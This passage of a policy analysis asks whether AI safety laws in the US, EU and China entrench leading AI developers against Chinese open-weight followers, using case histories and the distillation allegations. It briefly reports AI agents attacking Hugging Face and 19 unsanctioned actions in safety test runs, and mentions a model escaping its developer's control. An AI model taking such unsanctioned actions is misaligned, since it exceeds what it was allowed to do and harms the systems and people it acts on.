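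The claim that Chinese open-weight models would escape this testing comes from people who described a closed-door White House meeting on 4 August 2026 to reporters. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that officials told leading American companies that Chinese rivals' open-weight models would not be subject to testing. NDTV Profit's *China's Open-Weight Models Will Be Spared US Safety Tests* adds that the White House, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had no immediate comment. No official text supporting the claim has been published, and the framework itself may stay private.

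Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) instead emphasises that the framework exempts American open-weight models, and that only closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities would go to the government, still voluntarily. The two accounts are consistent if the programme covers only closed American models. Xinhua also reports that open-weight models might face review later if their capabilities improve sharply.

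If these reports are right, the federal programme covers the leading developers and exempts those trying to catch up. The Straits Times called the exemption a setback for Amodei, who wants mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. The exemption does little for Moonshot because the programme is voluntary, but it is hard to see how the programme could protect Anthropic from Moonshot.

The White House Accord is also voluntary. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, so it too applies to none of the Chinese followers.

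### The followers' releases and the start dates

| Date | Follower's release | Change in the rules |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | |
| April 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen 235B | |
| 2 August 2025 | | EU duties begin, without fines |
| 1 January 2026 | | California's SB 53 takes effect |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 | |
| 2 June 2026 | | Executive order on voluntary testing |
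| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | |
| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3 announced | |
| 27 July 2026 | Kimi K3's weights published | |
| 2 August 2026 | | EU can fine developers of general-purpose models |
| 1 January 2027 | | New York's law and part of Illinois's take effect |
| 1 January 2028 | | Illinois's framework and audit duties begin |

R1 came out more than six months before the first EU duty took effect. The EU gained the power to fine developers 17 days after Moonshot announced K3 and six days after Moonshot published the weights. Every follower's model in the table therefore came out before the EU could fine its developer. The EU's rule did not yet bind the rival, which is the first of the four conditions for entrenchment.

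California's law is a harder case because it was already enforceable when Moonshot released K3. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives the start date as 1 January 2026. But the companies that plainly met both of the law's tests were leaders such as OpenAI and Google, and the legislature wrote in the statute that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Because the law raises the leaders' costs and leaves most followers alone, it cannot entrench the leaders by raising their rivals' costs.

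The legal record is stronger evidence than catch-up against the claim that existing safety rules have already entrenched the leaders. The claim fails because no rule in force both covered the followers and carried a usable penalty, which would be true even if R1 and K3 had been bad models.

The 17 days also matter less for K3 than they seem to. The EU's transition period covers models that were on the market before August 2025, as R1 was. K3 came out later, so its developer has no grace period, and the Commission can now ask for its documents. If the rule hampers followers, the effect should appear in releases after August 2026. A few months of data are not enough to detect it, especially when the usual lag is four to ten months.

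### Whether rules can deter investment before they apply

People who worry about entrenchment can reply that investors may hold back well before rules take effect, so the start date is the wrong one to look at. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, before every release in the timeline, so the expected rules could already have discouraged investment.

No direct evidence has emerged that a developer lost funding because of these laws. The releases suggest that the expected rules did not deter DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai. But those companies are in China and may have expected Western regulators to leave them alone. A European or American startup could have been more cautious. The timeline can't rule out this effect because it omits projects that were never funded. People who fear such effects usually cite the EU's data-protection law as a precedent, but that law applied to nearly every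 firm with European customers, while the AI laws cover only a few developers.

The thresholds make strong deterrence unlikely in the United States. The covered follower in the earlier worked example, with $100 million in revenue and a hypothetical $20 million compliance cost, would fall below the upper tier of all three state laws. The smallest developer that owes the full duties has revenue of just over $500 million, so the same cost would be about 4% of its revenue. For an investor who expects a startup to reach that size, this would be a modest cost relative to a very good outcome.

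Uncertainty about future duties might deter investors more than the known cost of current ones, because investors can't estimate the cost of rules that haven't been written. New York's regulator may add reporting requirements by rule, and California's legislature wrote that further legislation might be needed to cover smaller developers. Still, when California's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions each year, it must consider whether developers can tell before training whether the law will cover them.

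The EU's enforcement date was public and close, but it does not seem to have put off European buyers. Huxiu reports that European companies moved faster towards Chinese models after the American export controls on Claude Fable 5. Siemens expanded its work with Alibaba's cloud business to build Qwen into its industrial software, and the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92% by switching to DeepSeek-V3. This is evidence about customers rather than investors, but the followers would also have been hurt if the expected rules had frightened customers away.

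### Whether early drafts fix later standards

The reply that early drafts shape later law has better evidence. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as modelled substantially on California's and New York's. All three laws use thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million, and many of their paragraphs match almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect created a national compliance standard, because developers release the same models everywhere.

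New York's bill originally covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amendments, signed in March 2026, replaced much of the text with language from California's law.

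But the change favoured the followers. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment replaced a test based on computing with one based on revenue, which narrowed the group of large developers. A follower with an expensive model and few sales could have owed the full duties under the old version, but would not now. So the standard that spread between the states exempts most followers.

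Illinois copied California's framework but added a yearly audit, the first such mandate in any state, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The auditor must have no financial stake in the developer and must have access to experts in frontier model safety. Few firms may qualify at first, which could make audits expensive. A developer whose revenue crosses $500 million after 2028 will have 90 days to hire an auditor, so Illinois does have the jump in costs at the threshold that Provos worries about.

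The federal draft moved the other way, cutting access from 90 days to 30. Later rules evidently keep the definitions from early drafts more reliably than the burdens. If so, any change to the thresholds in California's yearly review, which begins by January 2027, could spread to other states as the original thresholds did.

The politics of SB 53 don't fit a simple story of regulatory capture either. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill lists Anthropic as a supporter, alongside civil society, labour and AI safety groups. Two industry associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, and three other business groups wanted amendments. Anthropic could have gained from a law that made other leading developers adopt practices it already followed, but it would have gained little against followers below the threshold unless later laws lowered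 that threshold.

### Whether voluntary commitments harden into law

Voluntary commitments have already become law at least once, in California's SB 53. The legislature found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as best practice, that not all of them reported consistently, and that mandatory reporting was therefore necessary. New York's law contains a nearly identical finding. Provos describes this sequence, in which the leaders' existing habits become other firms' legal duties.

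The laws also make a company's own promises enforceable, since a large developer can be fined for failing to follow its published framework, even though it wrote most of the content itself. This might encourage developers to promise less. Letting developers write their own frameworks also limits the harm to rivals, because a smaller developer that grows past the threshold can write one suited to its own models instead of copying Anthropic's.

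Federal guidance could also become binding through state law. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal guidance document as a substitute for the state's incident-reporting rules. A developer that chooses this route breaks state law if it fails to meet the federal standard. Illinois has a similar provision but requires the federal standard to include independent audits. A future federal document based on the White House Accord could perhaps qualify, though the Accord as signed is only a set of commitments.

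Two law firms expect the federal testing programme to become harder to refuse. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes it as voluntary in form but backed by substantial institutions, including the benchmark and the review period. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* suggests that participation may become an industry norm. Xinhua reports that some industry representatives said releasing a model without the review would carry risks.

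These are predictions, and under section 3(c) a mandatory version would need a different legal basis. The programme would also have to change its coverage before it could entrench the leaders. If it became mandatory only for closed American models, it would delay each major release from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by up to 30 days, while Moonshot could publish without waiting. The delay would hurt a closed American newcomer most, because it would have no older model to sell in the meantime.

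### Compliance costs compared with training costs

There appears to be no published estimate of the total cost of complying with any of these laws. The statutes list penalties and fees but not the costs of staff, testing or audits. Any claim that compliance costs are ruinous or trivial is therefore guesswork for now.

The legal texts allow some rough limits on the burden. New York's abandoned cost test suggests that legislators had in mind models that cost over $100 million to train. The hypothetical $20 million duty would add at most 20% to that cost in the year of training. It would be more than three times the training cost of under $6 million reported for R1, but a model that cheap would be very unlikely to reach 10^26 operations, so its developer wouldn't owe the duty. The American thresholds thus exclude the cheap followers for whom a flat cost would matter most. The EU's lower threshold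 covers more of them.

Penalties also limit what a developer would spend on compliance if it cared only about money. Such a company would have to expect about seven $3 million Illinois fines a year before a $20 million compliance programme paid for itself. But companies also care about their reputation, and a hospital or bank may refuse to buy from a supplier that is breaking the law. In the EU, the risk of losing market access could matter more than the fine.

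New York and Illinois will each charge large developers a "pro rata" share of the cost of running their schemes, but regulators have yet to decide how to divide it. If they divide it equally, a developer with $500 million in revenue will pay as much as Anthropic, whose revenue run rate was $81 billion in November 2026. If they divide it in proportion to revenue, Anthropic will pay about 160 times as much as the smaller developer, and the fee will give it no advantage.

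## Case histories: how followers caught up and under which rules

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI came within months of the leaders with far less computing power. Western safety law hardly affected them, but since 2023 Chinese law has required developers to register and test generative models before the public can use them. Followers based in the West, such as Mistral in France, offer a closer test of Western rules, but there are few such companies.

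### The compute gap

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), put together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A developer with less computing runs fewer experiments, trains smaller models and serves fewer customers. Experiments take up most of the computing budget at AI companies. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so they still have to do their own research even though they learn from the leaders.

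Followers can try to catch up by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or training on the leaders' outputs. Epoch points out that a method narrows the gap only if it helps followers more than leaders.

Followers probably don't have an advantage in inventing new methods. China has plenty of talent, and more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree there, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. But the leading labs can test more ideas and pay researchers more. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

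Copying methods helps followers a little more. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a similar system within seven months, knowing only the outline of the design. It scored 80.3% on a test where AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%, using about half the computing power. Several developers also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. But a follower that learns a new method still needs perhaps three months to train a model with it, and meanwhile the leaders keep working and reading the followers' papers.

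Epoch thinks followers gain most from training on the leaders' outputs. DeepSeek demonstrated the technique by training several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen on answers from its own R1. The table gives their scores on two mathematics tests (AIME and MATH) and on GPQA's science questions. Active parameters are those a model uses for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
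| DeepSeek R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen trained on R1 | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen trained on R1 | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen trained on R1 | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen trained on R1 | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest Qwen model scored 86% as high as R1 on MATH but only 36% as high on AIME, so the benefit of distillation depends heavily on the test. Epoch tentatively guesses that distillation can substitute for a several-fold increase in a follower's computing across a broad range of skills, though probably not a tenfold increase.

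The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has estimated an answer to the same question in months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports the institute's estimate that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, counting what the Chinese rent abroad. On past trends, that advantage alone should give a lead of about 13 months, which distillation shortens by about 6.5 months. The remaining lead is close to the seven-month average lag that Epoch measured between Chinese and American models. The agreement is encouraging, but evidence on how much distillation helps is scarce, and the institute relied partly on the R1 experiments in the table.

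### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, the startup connected to the hedge fund High-Flyer, released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later. Epoch estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, compared with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1. That puts R1 below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and far below the American states' threshold of 10^26. A reported training cost of under $6 million, compared with over $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, unsettled investors (Music Business Worldwide, *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*). However, Epoch considers many claims about R1's low cost overstated.

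DeepSeek's researchers found real savings. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's particularly effective version of a "mixture of experts", a design that divides a model into many parts and uses only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek also developed a way to compress the data a model stores about earlier text, and a training method that compares several of the model's answers to the same question and rewards the better ones. It published these methods, so the leaders can use them too.

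DeepSeek loosened its licences over time. V3's licence restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use, while R1's allowed almost anything. In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4 in two versions, with 1.6 trillion and 284 billion parameters, according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026).

DeepSeek's success brought new controls in China. According to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), authorities in Zhejiang province reportedly screen investors before they meet the company's management and have told headhunters to leave its staff alone. Some employees have reportedly surrendered their passports. These controls protect state secrets rather than the public, but they could easily slow a startup more than a reporting requirement would.

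### Alibaba's Qwen

Alibaba is an established technology group with its own cloud business and AI chips. These let it maintain Qwen models of many sizes and types, whereas smaller developers concentrate on one flagship. It was working on Qwen well before R1 appeared. In 2024 the licences for some Qwen 2.5 models allowed only research, but in 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3 under a licence that permits commercial use. That September, Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models.

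Epoch notes that Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024 and has recently moved further toward closed releases. Alibaba therefore competes with the leaders for paying customers while also supplying free models.

Governments have treated Alibaba more harshly than most followers, through two measures unrelated to AI safety. China fined it $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices during a 2020–2022 crackdown on technology companies. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* reports that the Pentagon added it to a list of Chinese military companies on 8 June 2026 and that Alibaba sued two weeks later.

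### Moonshot AI

Moonshot is a startup with far fewer resources. In February 2026 it was reportedly seeking funding at a valuation of $10 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026). Anthropic's market value in November 2026 was 180 times that amount.

Moonshot focused on a single line of models for coding and using software tools. The first preview of Kimi K2, from July 2025, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index. A September update scored 49, and a reasoning version scored 66 before the end of the year. Most of the improvement therefore came with step-by-step reasoning, which OpenAI had pioneered. Moonshot says the much larger K3 turns computing power into capability more efficiently than its predecessor, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic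 technology*. American officials claimed that Moonshot had obtained Nvidia hardware despite export controls, so it is uncertain how much computing power it had.

### The distillation allegations

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude and training their own models on the results. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it alleged that the companies gained access through resellers. It said it had identified them with "high confidence" from IP addresses and request metadata, which in Moonshot's case it said matched the public profiles of senior staff. It also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

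The alleged volumes differ enormously. The token estimates below assume 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure that Epoch takes from the researcher Nathan Lambert.

| Developer | Alleged exchanges | Estimated tokens | Alleged targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 billion | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | 34 billion | Tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
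| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 billion | Coding and tool use on long tasks |

Training the Qwen models on R1's outputs took about 4 billion tokens. MiniMax and Moonshot allegedly took far more than that from Claude, which could have improved their models substantially. DeepSeek allegedly took less than half the Qwen figure, so Claude is unlikely to explain much of its progress even if the allegation is true. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI separately told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work.

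None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations. In a letter of 10 June, Anthropic also alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks. Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder".

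In July the White House's Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Researchers replied that there was no evidence of this, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Moonshot had made no statement by 24 July.

Anthropic later made a different kind of charge in a report, alleging that Moonshot had used 5,380 fake accounts to pass its own users' questions to Claude and present the answers as Kimi's, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in one case. China's commerce ministry had already said that American charges of industrial-scale distillation had no factual or legal basis.

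Opinions differ on how much distillation contributed to the catch-up. Three American security agencies called it "the core" of the accused companies' strategy in a joint report described by Caixin Global (2026). Kyle Chan, testifying to the House select committee on China, accepted that the distillation campaigns were serious but said that they improve a model only to a limited extent and that Chinese developers have made genuine innovations. The newsletter Interconnected, whose author visited most of the leading Chinese developers, objected to treating accusations against three companies as a description of the whole country.

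Anthropic has an interest in the answer. It argued that distillation makes the followers look more inventive than they are, and therefore strengthens the case for restricting chip exports. In the June letter it asked Congress to penalise Chinese developers that distil. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* cites critics who accused Anthropic of seeking tighter regulation to keep its advantage, and of hypocrisy, since AI developers commonly train on copyrighted work without permission. Helen Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that the American companies regarded distillation as a breach of their terms of service, which makes it a contractual matter. Osmonbekov (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that existing export controls don't cover it. A law against distillation would therefore be a new barrier that one of the leaders had requested,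 although it would not be a safety rule in the sense of testing or auditing.

### Why long tasks are harder to copy

A mathematics solution is easy to learn from because it contains everything the student model needs to reproduce. Long tasks are harder to learn from because each action changes what the model has to deal with next, and repairing a large program takes hundreds of actions. A record of Claude doing the job covers only the situations Claude got into, not those a weaker model creates through its own mistakes.

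Suppose a copied model chooses the right action 99% of the time but never recovers from a wrong one. It will finish a 10-step task about 90% of the time and a 100-step task only 37% of the time. To learn to recover, a model needs reinforcement learning on many multi-step tasks. Epoch, following Lambert, thinks followers still have to build the practice environments and pay for this training themselves. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, similarly says that a copied model's abilities depend partly on the computing power available to train it.

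In the AI Security Institute's tests, GLM-5.2 was further behind on whole simulated networks than on short hacking tasks, perhaps partly because long tasks are difficult to copy.

ChinaTalk's article gives reasons to doubt that skill at long tasks is safe from imitation. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. But a developer who uses Claude to write software still sees the actions it takes, such as editing a file or running a test. A follower can check the resulting code automatically, train on whatever works and continue with its own reinforcement learning. DeepSeek allegedly had Claude grade answers, which would supply the rewards for such training. Followers are also closest to the leaders in coding, which involves many long tasks. The leaders' outputs probably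 reduce the reinforcement learning that followers need to do, but don't replace it.

### Copying and taking the lead

A follower that trains on a leader's outputs mostly learns to do what the leader's model can already do. Of the methods Epoch considers, only invention gives a follower a chance to overtake the leader, although catching up could make it easier to overtake later. Every model at the frontier of Epoch's index since 2023 has come from the United States.

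A follower can still beat another model at particular tasks, though that is far from leading the field. A White House memo of April 2026 said that distilled models fall short of the originals. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this is no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1.

Followers' dependence on the leaders also makes catch-up weaker evidence that the leaders have no moat. If the leaders' own products supply half of what closes the gap, the leaders can partly reopen it by restricting who may use their best models. A safety rule could have the same effect by accident. ChinaTalk's article considers a rule that makes American developers hold new models back for an extra six months of testing. Chinese developers would lose about six months of fresh material to learn from, so the rule might leave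 the true gap unchanged or even widen it. Such a rule would slow followers it doesn't cover, an effect missing from the usual account of raising rivals' costs.

### China's rules on generative AI

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes that China has had the world's most burdensome AI regulations for four years and that it largely caught up with the United States in that time (*Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, 2026).

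The most important of these rules is a 2023 regulation on generative AI. Its main purpose is to keep models from producing content that violates Chinese censorship rules. Developers must register their models with the government and test them before the public can use them. The tests include thousands of questions on "sensitive" subjects, from subversion of state power to age discrimination, and a model must answer at least 90% of them "correctly". Developers must also screen their training data, and since 2025 they have had to label AI-generated content.

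This regulation is much closer to approval before release than anything in the American state laws. Some companies waited several months to find out whether regulators would let them launch. Others saw the requirements, gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses of AI. The regulation therefore deterred some firms from entering the market, and the histories of DeepSeek and Moonshot leave those firms out.

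Sheehan thinks money, talent and computing power matter far more than policy, and he does not claim that regulation caused the catch-up. But he does credit China's way of regulating, in which officials issue narrow rules quickly and revise them, and companies help to write technical standards. Regulators began with a crude understanding of the technology but have become more reasonable after years of meetings with developers. Registrations rose from 64 services in 2023 to 238 in 2024.

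Sheehan's earlier work with Scott Singer qualifies this account, because the rules did not simply get stricter as Chinese developers caught up. The April 2023 draft would have required developers to guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and outputs, which was effectively impossible. After Chinese scholars objected publicly and companies such as Baidu lobbied privately, the final July 2023 version was much softer, though still burdensome. Singer and Sheehan call the years from late 2022 to early 2025 China's "Catch-Up Era", in which the government relaxed its controls to help the industry grow.

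The government was also helping them. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes an $8.2 billion state fund for AI startups and subsidised computing, although it credits private companies with most of the progress. Chinese regulation and censorship had long shielded domestic technology companies from their main Western competitors. That protection may have helped offset the cost of the tests.

China's rules might have entrenched large Chinese companies like Baidu and Alibaba, which could best afford the tests and the lawyers. People who use China as an example usually compare DeepSeek with OpenAI, which the rules helped to keep out and so could not have entrenched. The better comparison is with the large Chinese companies, and Chinese startups did well against them. Meinhardt and colleagues list the 25 open-weight models that scored highest on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models'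 answers, as of 4 December 2025. The startups DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai made 13 of them, Alibaba made nine and Baidu made none. Baidu's chief executive had long praised closed models, but the company opened the weights of its Ernie 4.5 in 2025, citing DeepSeek as a motive.

China's regulation applied to these startups and probably cost them more, relative to their size, than it cost Alibaba. The strongest of them still overtook larger firms. This is better evidence against entrenchment than any comparison with American rules that never applied to DeepSeek, though it concerns a different kind of rule.

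### Content rules and frontier safety rules

One objection is that censorship tests and frontier safety tests cost different amounts. A developer can automate several thousand censorship questions and reuse most of the work for its next model. Frontier tests look for dangerous abilities, such as planning a cyberattack. They need scarce experts and become more demanding as models improve. An audit like the one in Illinois adds an outside firm's fee. Even if a developer passed China's tests cheaply, investors would learn little about the cost of passing frontier tests and audits.

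The consequences of failing also differ. A developer whose model gives a forbidden political answer can train it to refuse and try again. If a model is too good at hacking, the developer can add similar refusals, but anyone who downloads the weights can try to remove them. A closed developer can monitor its users and block suspicious requests, so an open-weight developer has fewer ways to satisfy a strict safety regulator, whatever its budget.

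In other respects the Chinese rules are more burdensome. They cover models that the general public uses, while most of the American duties fall only on developers with revenue above $500 million. Sheehan judges that neither Trump's order nor the other American proposals under serious consideration would require nearly as much compliance work as China's rules. This supports the view that reporting, disclosure and modest testing need not stop a capable follower, but it gives little reassurance about a rule that could forbid the release of open weights.

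### Mistral and the American developers

Mistral, a venture-funded startup founded in Paris in 2023, is the clearest example of a new entrant operating under Western rules. It signed the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, and the European Commission can enforce its rules against a company in Paris much more easily than against one in Beijing.

Four months after the AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models began, Mistral Large 3 was the only open-weight model from outside China and the United States among the top 25 on Chatbot Arena. The table shows each selected developer's highest-ranked model, based on Meinhardt and colleagues' figures.

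| Developer | Type of company | Model | Arena score | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Chinese startup | GLM-4.6 | 1442 | 56 |
| Moonshot AI | Chinese startup | Kimi K2 Thinking | 1438 | 66 |
| Mistral | French startup | Mistral Large 3 | 1429 | 40 |
| Alibaba | Chinese technology group | Qwen3-VL-235B | 1427 | 49 |
| DeepSeek | Chinese startup | R1, May 2025 update | 1426 | 57 |
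| OpenAI | American leader | gpt-oss-120b | 1368 | 59 |

Arena scores work like Elo ratings, so Mistral's 13-point deficit to Z.ai's GLM-4.6 means voters would prefer GLM-4.6 only about 52% of the time. Mistral was well behind on the harder tests in the Artificial Analysis index. Part of that gap may come from step-by-step reasoning, which raised the score of one DeepSeek model from 47 to 58. But Mistral trailed even the non-reasoning version of that model by seven points.

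The EU's rules probably don't explain that deficit, because they were so new and the Commission could not yet fine anybody. Mistral's position shows that a European startup could remain competitive while preparing to comply. It is unclear how much the preparation cost, and a company's decision to sign a code shows only that it thought signing was worthwhile.

The large American companies that publish weights are a separate case because they are not new entrants. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b ranked below 22 Chinese models, but OpenAI kept much better models closed. Meta promoted open weights for years, but by April 2026 it was reportedly preparing a closed successor to Llama, with open versions to follow "eventually", according to Epoch. No Llama model was among the top 25. These companies had the money and computing power to publish stronger open models, so American open weights were weak largely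 because of business decisions.

Legitimate copying can also help smaller American developers build models with less training. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research organisation, used distillation in developing Olmo 3, which CNAS (2026) lists as a legitimate use of the technique. According to Epoch, Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. But it does not compete with frontier models. A developer like this would have at most the light duties imposed by American state laws.

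xAI, the company that Elon Musk founded in 2023, entered by spending heavily. Its Grok models were among the largest American training runs, although Epoch suspects that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were inefficient for their size. It became one of the four companies whose closed models Taboga counted on OpenRouter. Capital could evidently buy a new American firm a place near the front before any state law took effect, but it takes an amount that few founders can raise.

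No new American firm had an open-weight model among the top 25 in December 2025, a month before California's law took effect. Computing costs and the difficulty of earning money from a free model explain this more simply than fear of rules that would have exempted most newcomers. China's six leading AI companies, most of which publish their best models, together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours.

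### Rules, computing power or capital

Computing power best explains the followers' position, and capital matters largely because it buys computing. Sources with different interests agree that computing is a major constraint, including Epoch in its calculations, RAND in its review of Chinese policy, and Sheehan. Anthropic also agrees, describing Chinese developers as having world-class talent but too few chips, though it uses this to argue for tighter export controls.

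The chip export controls are also government rules, and they come closer than any AI safety law to meeting the conditions for entrenchment. They are in force, they burden Chinese followers but not American leaders, and they restrict access to chips, the most expensive thing a follower needs. Their stated purpose is national security. Followers have softened their effect by stockpiling chips before the controls tightened, renting computing abroad and, allegedly, smuggling. Still, the controls are a more likely example of a rule that has already helped the leaders than the AI laws of California or the EU.

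These cases cannot isolate the effect of safety rules. Mistral and Moonshot are both young startups with open-weight models, but besides the rules they face, they differ in their home markets, government support, access to chips and alleged use of Claude. Any of these could explain a difference of a few points between their models. It would help to study a few more European startups of similar size, especially if some were above a legal threshold and others were below it. Records of developers that cut back or gave up, like the Chinese companies that abandoned generative AI in 2023, would also help.

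## Proposed rules: what would make entrenchment likely

Followers' success can strengthen the entrenchment worry as well as weaken it, because a leader with a cheaper rival four months behind could gain much more from protective rules than a leader with a secure position. Kristy Loke and Max von Thun both suspect the American companies of thinking this way. Loke told Tom's Hardware that the calls for a slower pace come from "some commercial anxiety" as well as safety concerns. Von Thun called the companies "definitely vulnerable". Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race that its CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed to slow.

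The leaders cite safety as their reason, and the year's incidents make that credible. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and later that month the AI Security Institute logged 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

### Why motive does not settle the effect

Anthropic's own proposals show that a company's motives reveal little about the rule it proposes. In October 2026 Politico reported on a draft bill that the company had been showing members of Congress. The draft let the government block a model only when a catastrophe, defined as over 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, was both foreseeable and imminent. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department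 would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

A company that wanted an approval power to keep rivals out would be unlikely to have written this draft, because the power would almost never apply. Safety advocates attacked the draft as too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, thought it seemed to put business interests ahead of safety and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic had promised revisions. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei asked for a much broader power to block any model that presents an unacceptable risk.

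Self-interest can therefore lead a leading AI developer to support weak rules, which burden it less, or strong ones, which might burden its rivals more. Readers can tell which kind a rule is only from its terms.

### Where the proposals stand

The four conditions for entrenchment are that a rule binds the rival, costs the rival more relative to its size than it costs the incumbent, adds substantially to the cost of entry, and leaves the rival no way to serve the market from outside. The table applies these conditions to the main proposals as of early December 2026.

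| Proposal | Whom it covers | Could followers escape it? | Effect on the leaders' position | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory tests, evaluators and a power to block | Developers at or near the frontier | Below the threshold, yes. Abroad, yes, if American hosts may still run their models | Stronger against American challengers, weaker against Chinese ones | Several competing bills and drafts |
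| Wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build its successor | The same developers | The same | Weaker | No bill text |
| Antitrust exemption for safety cooperation | Companies that cooperate | They are outside it | Little change by itself | Requested from Congress |
| Limits on Chinese open-weight models | Chinese developers and probably American hosts | By downloading the weights, if they have the hardware | Stronger | Under debate |
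| Tighter chip and distillation controls | Chinese developers, chip sellers, cloud companies | Partly | Stronger | Bills before Congress |
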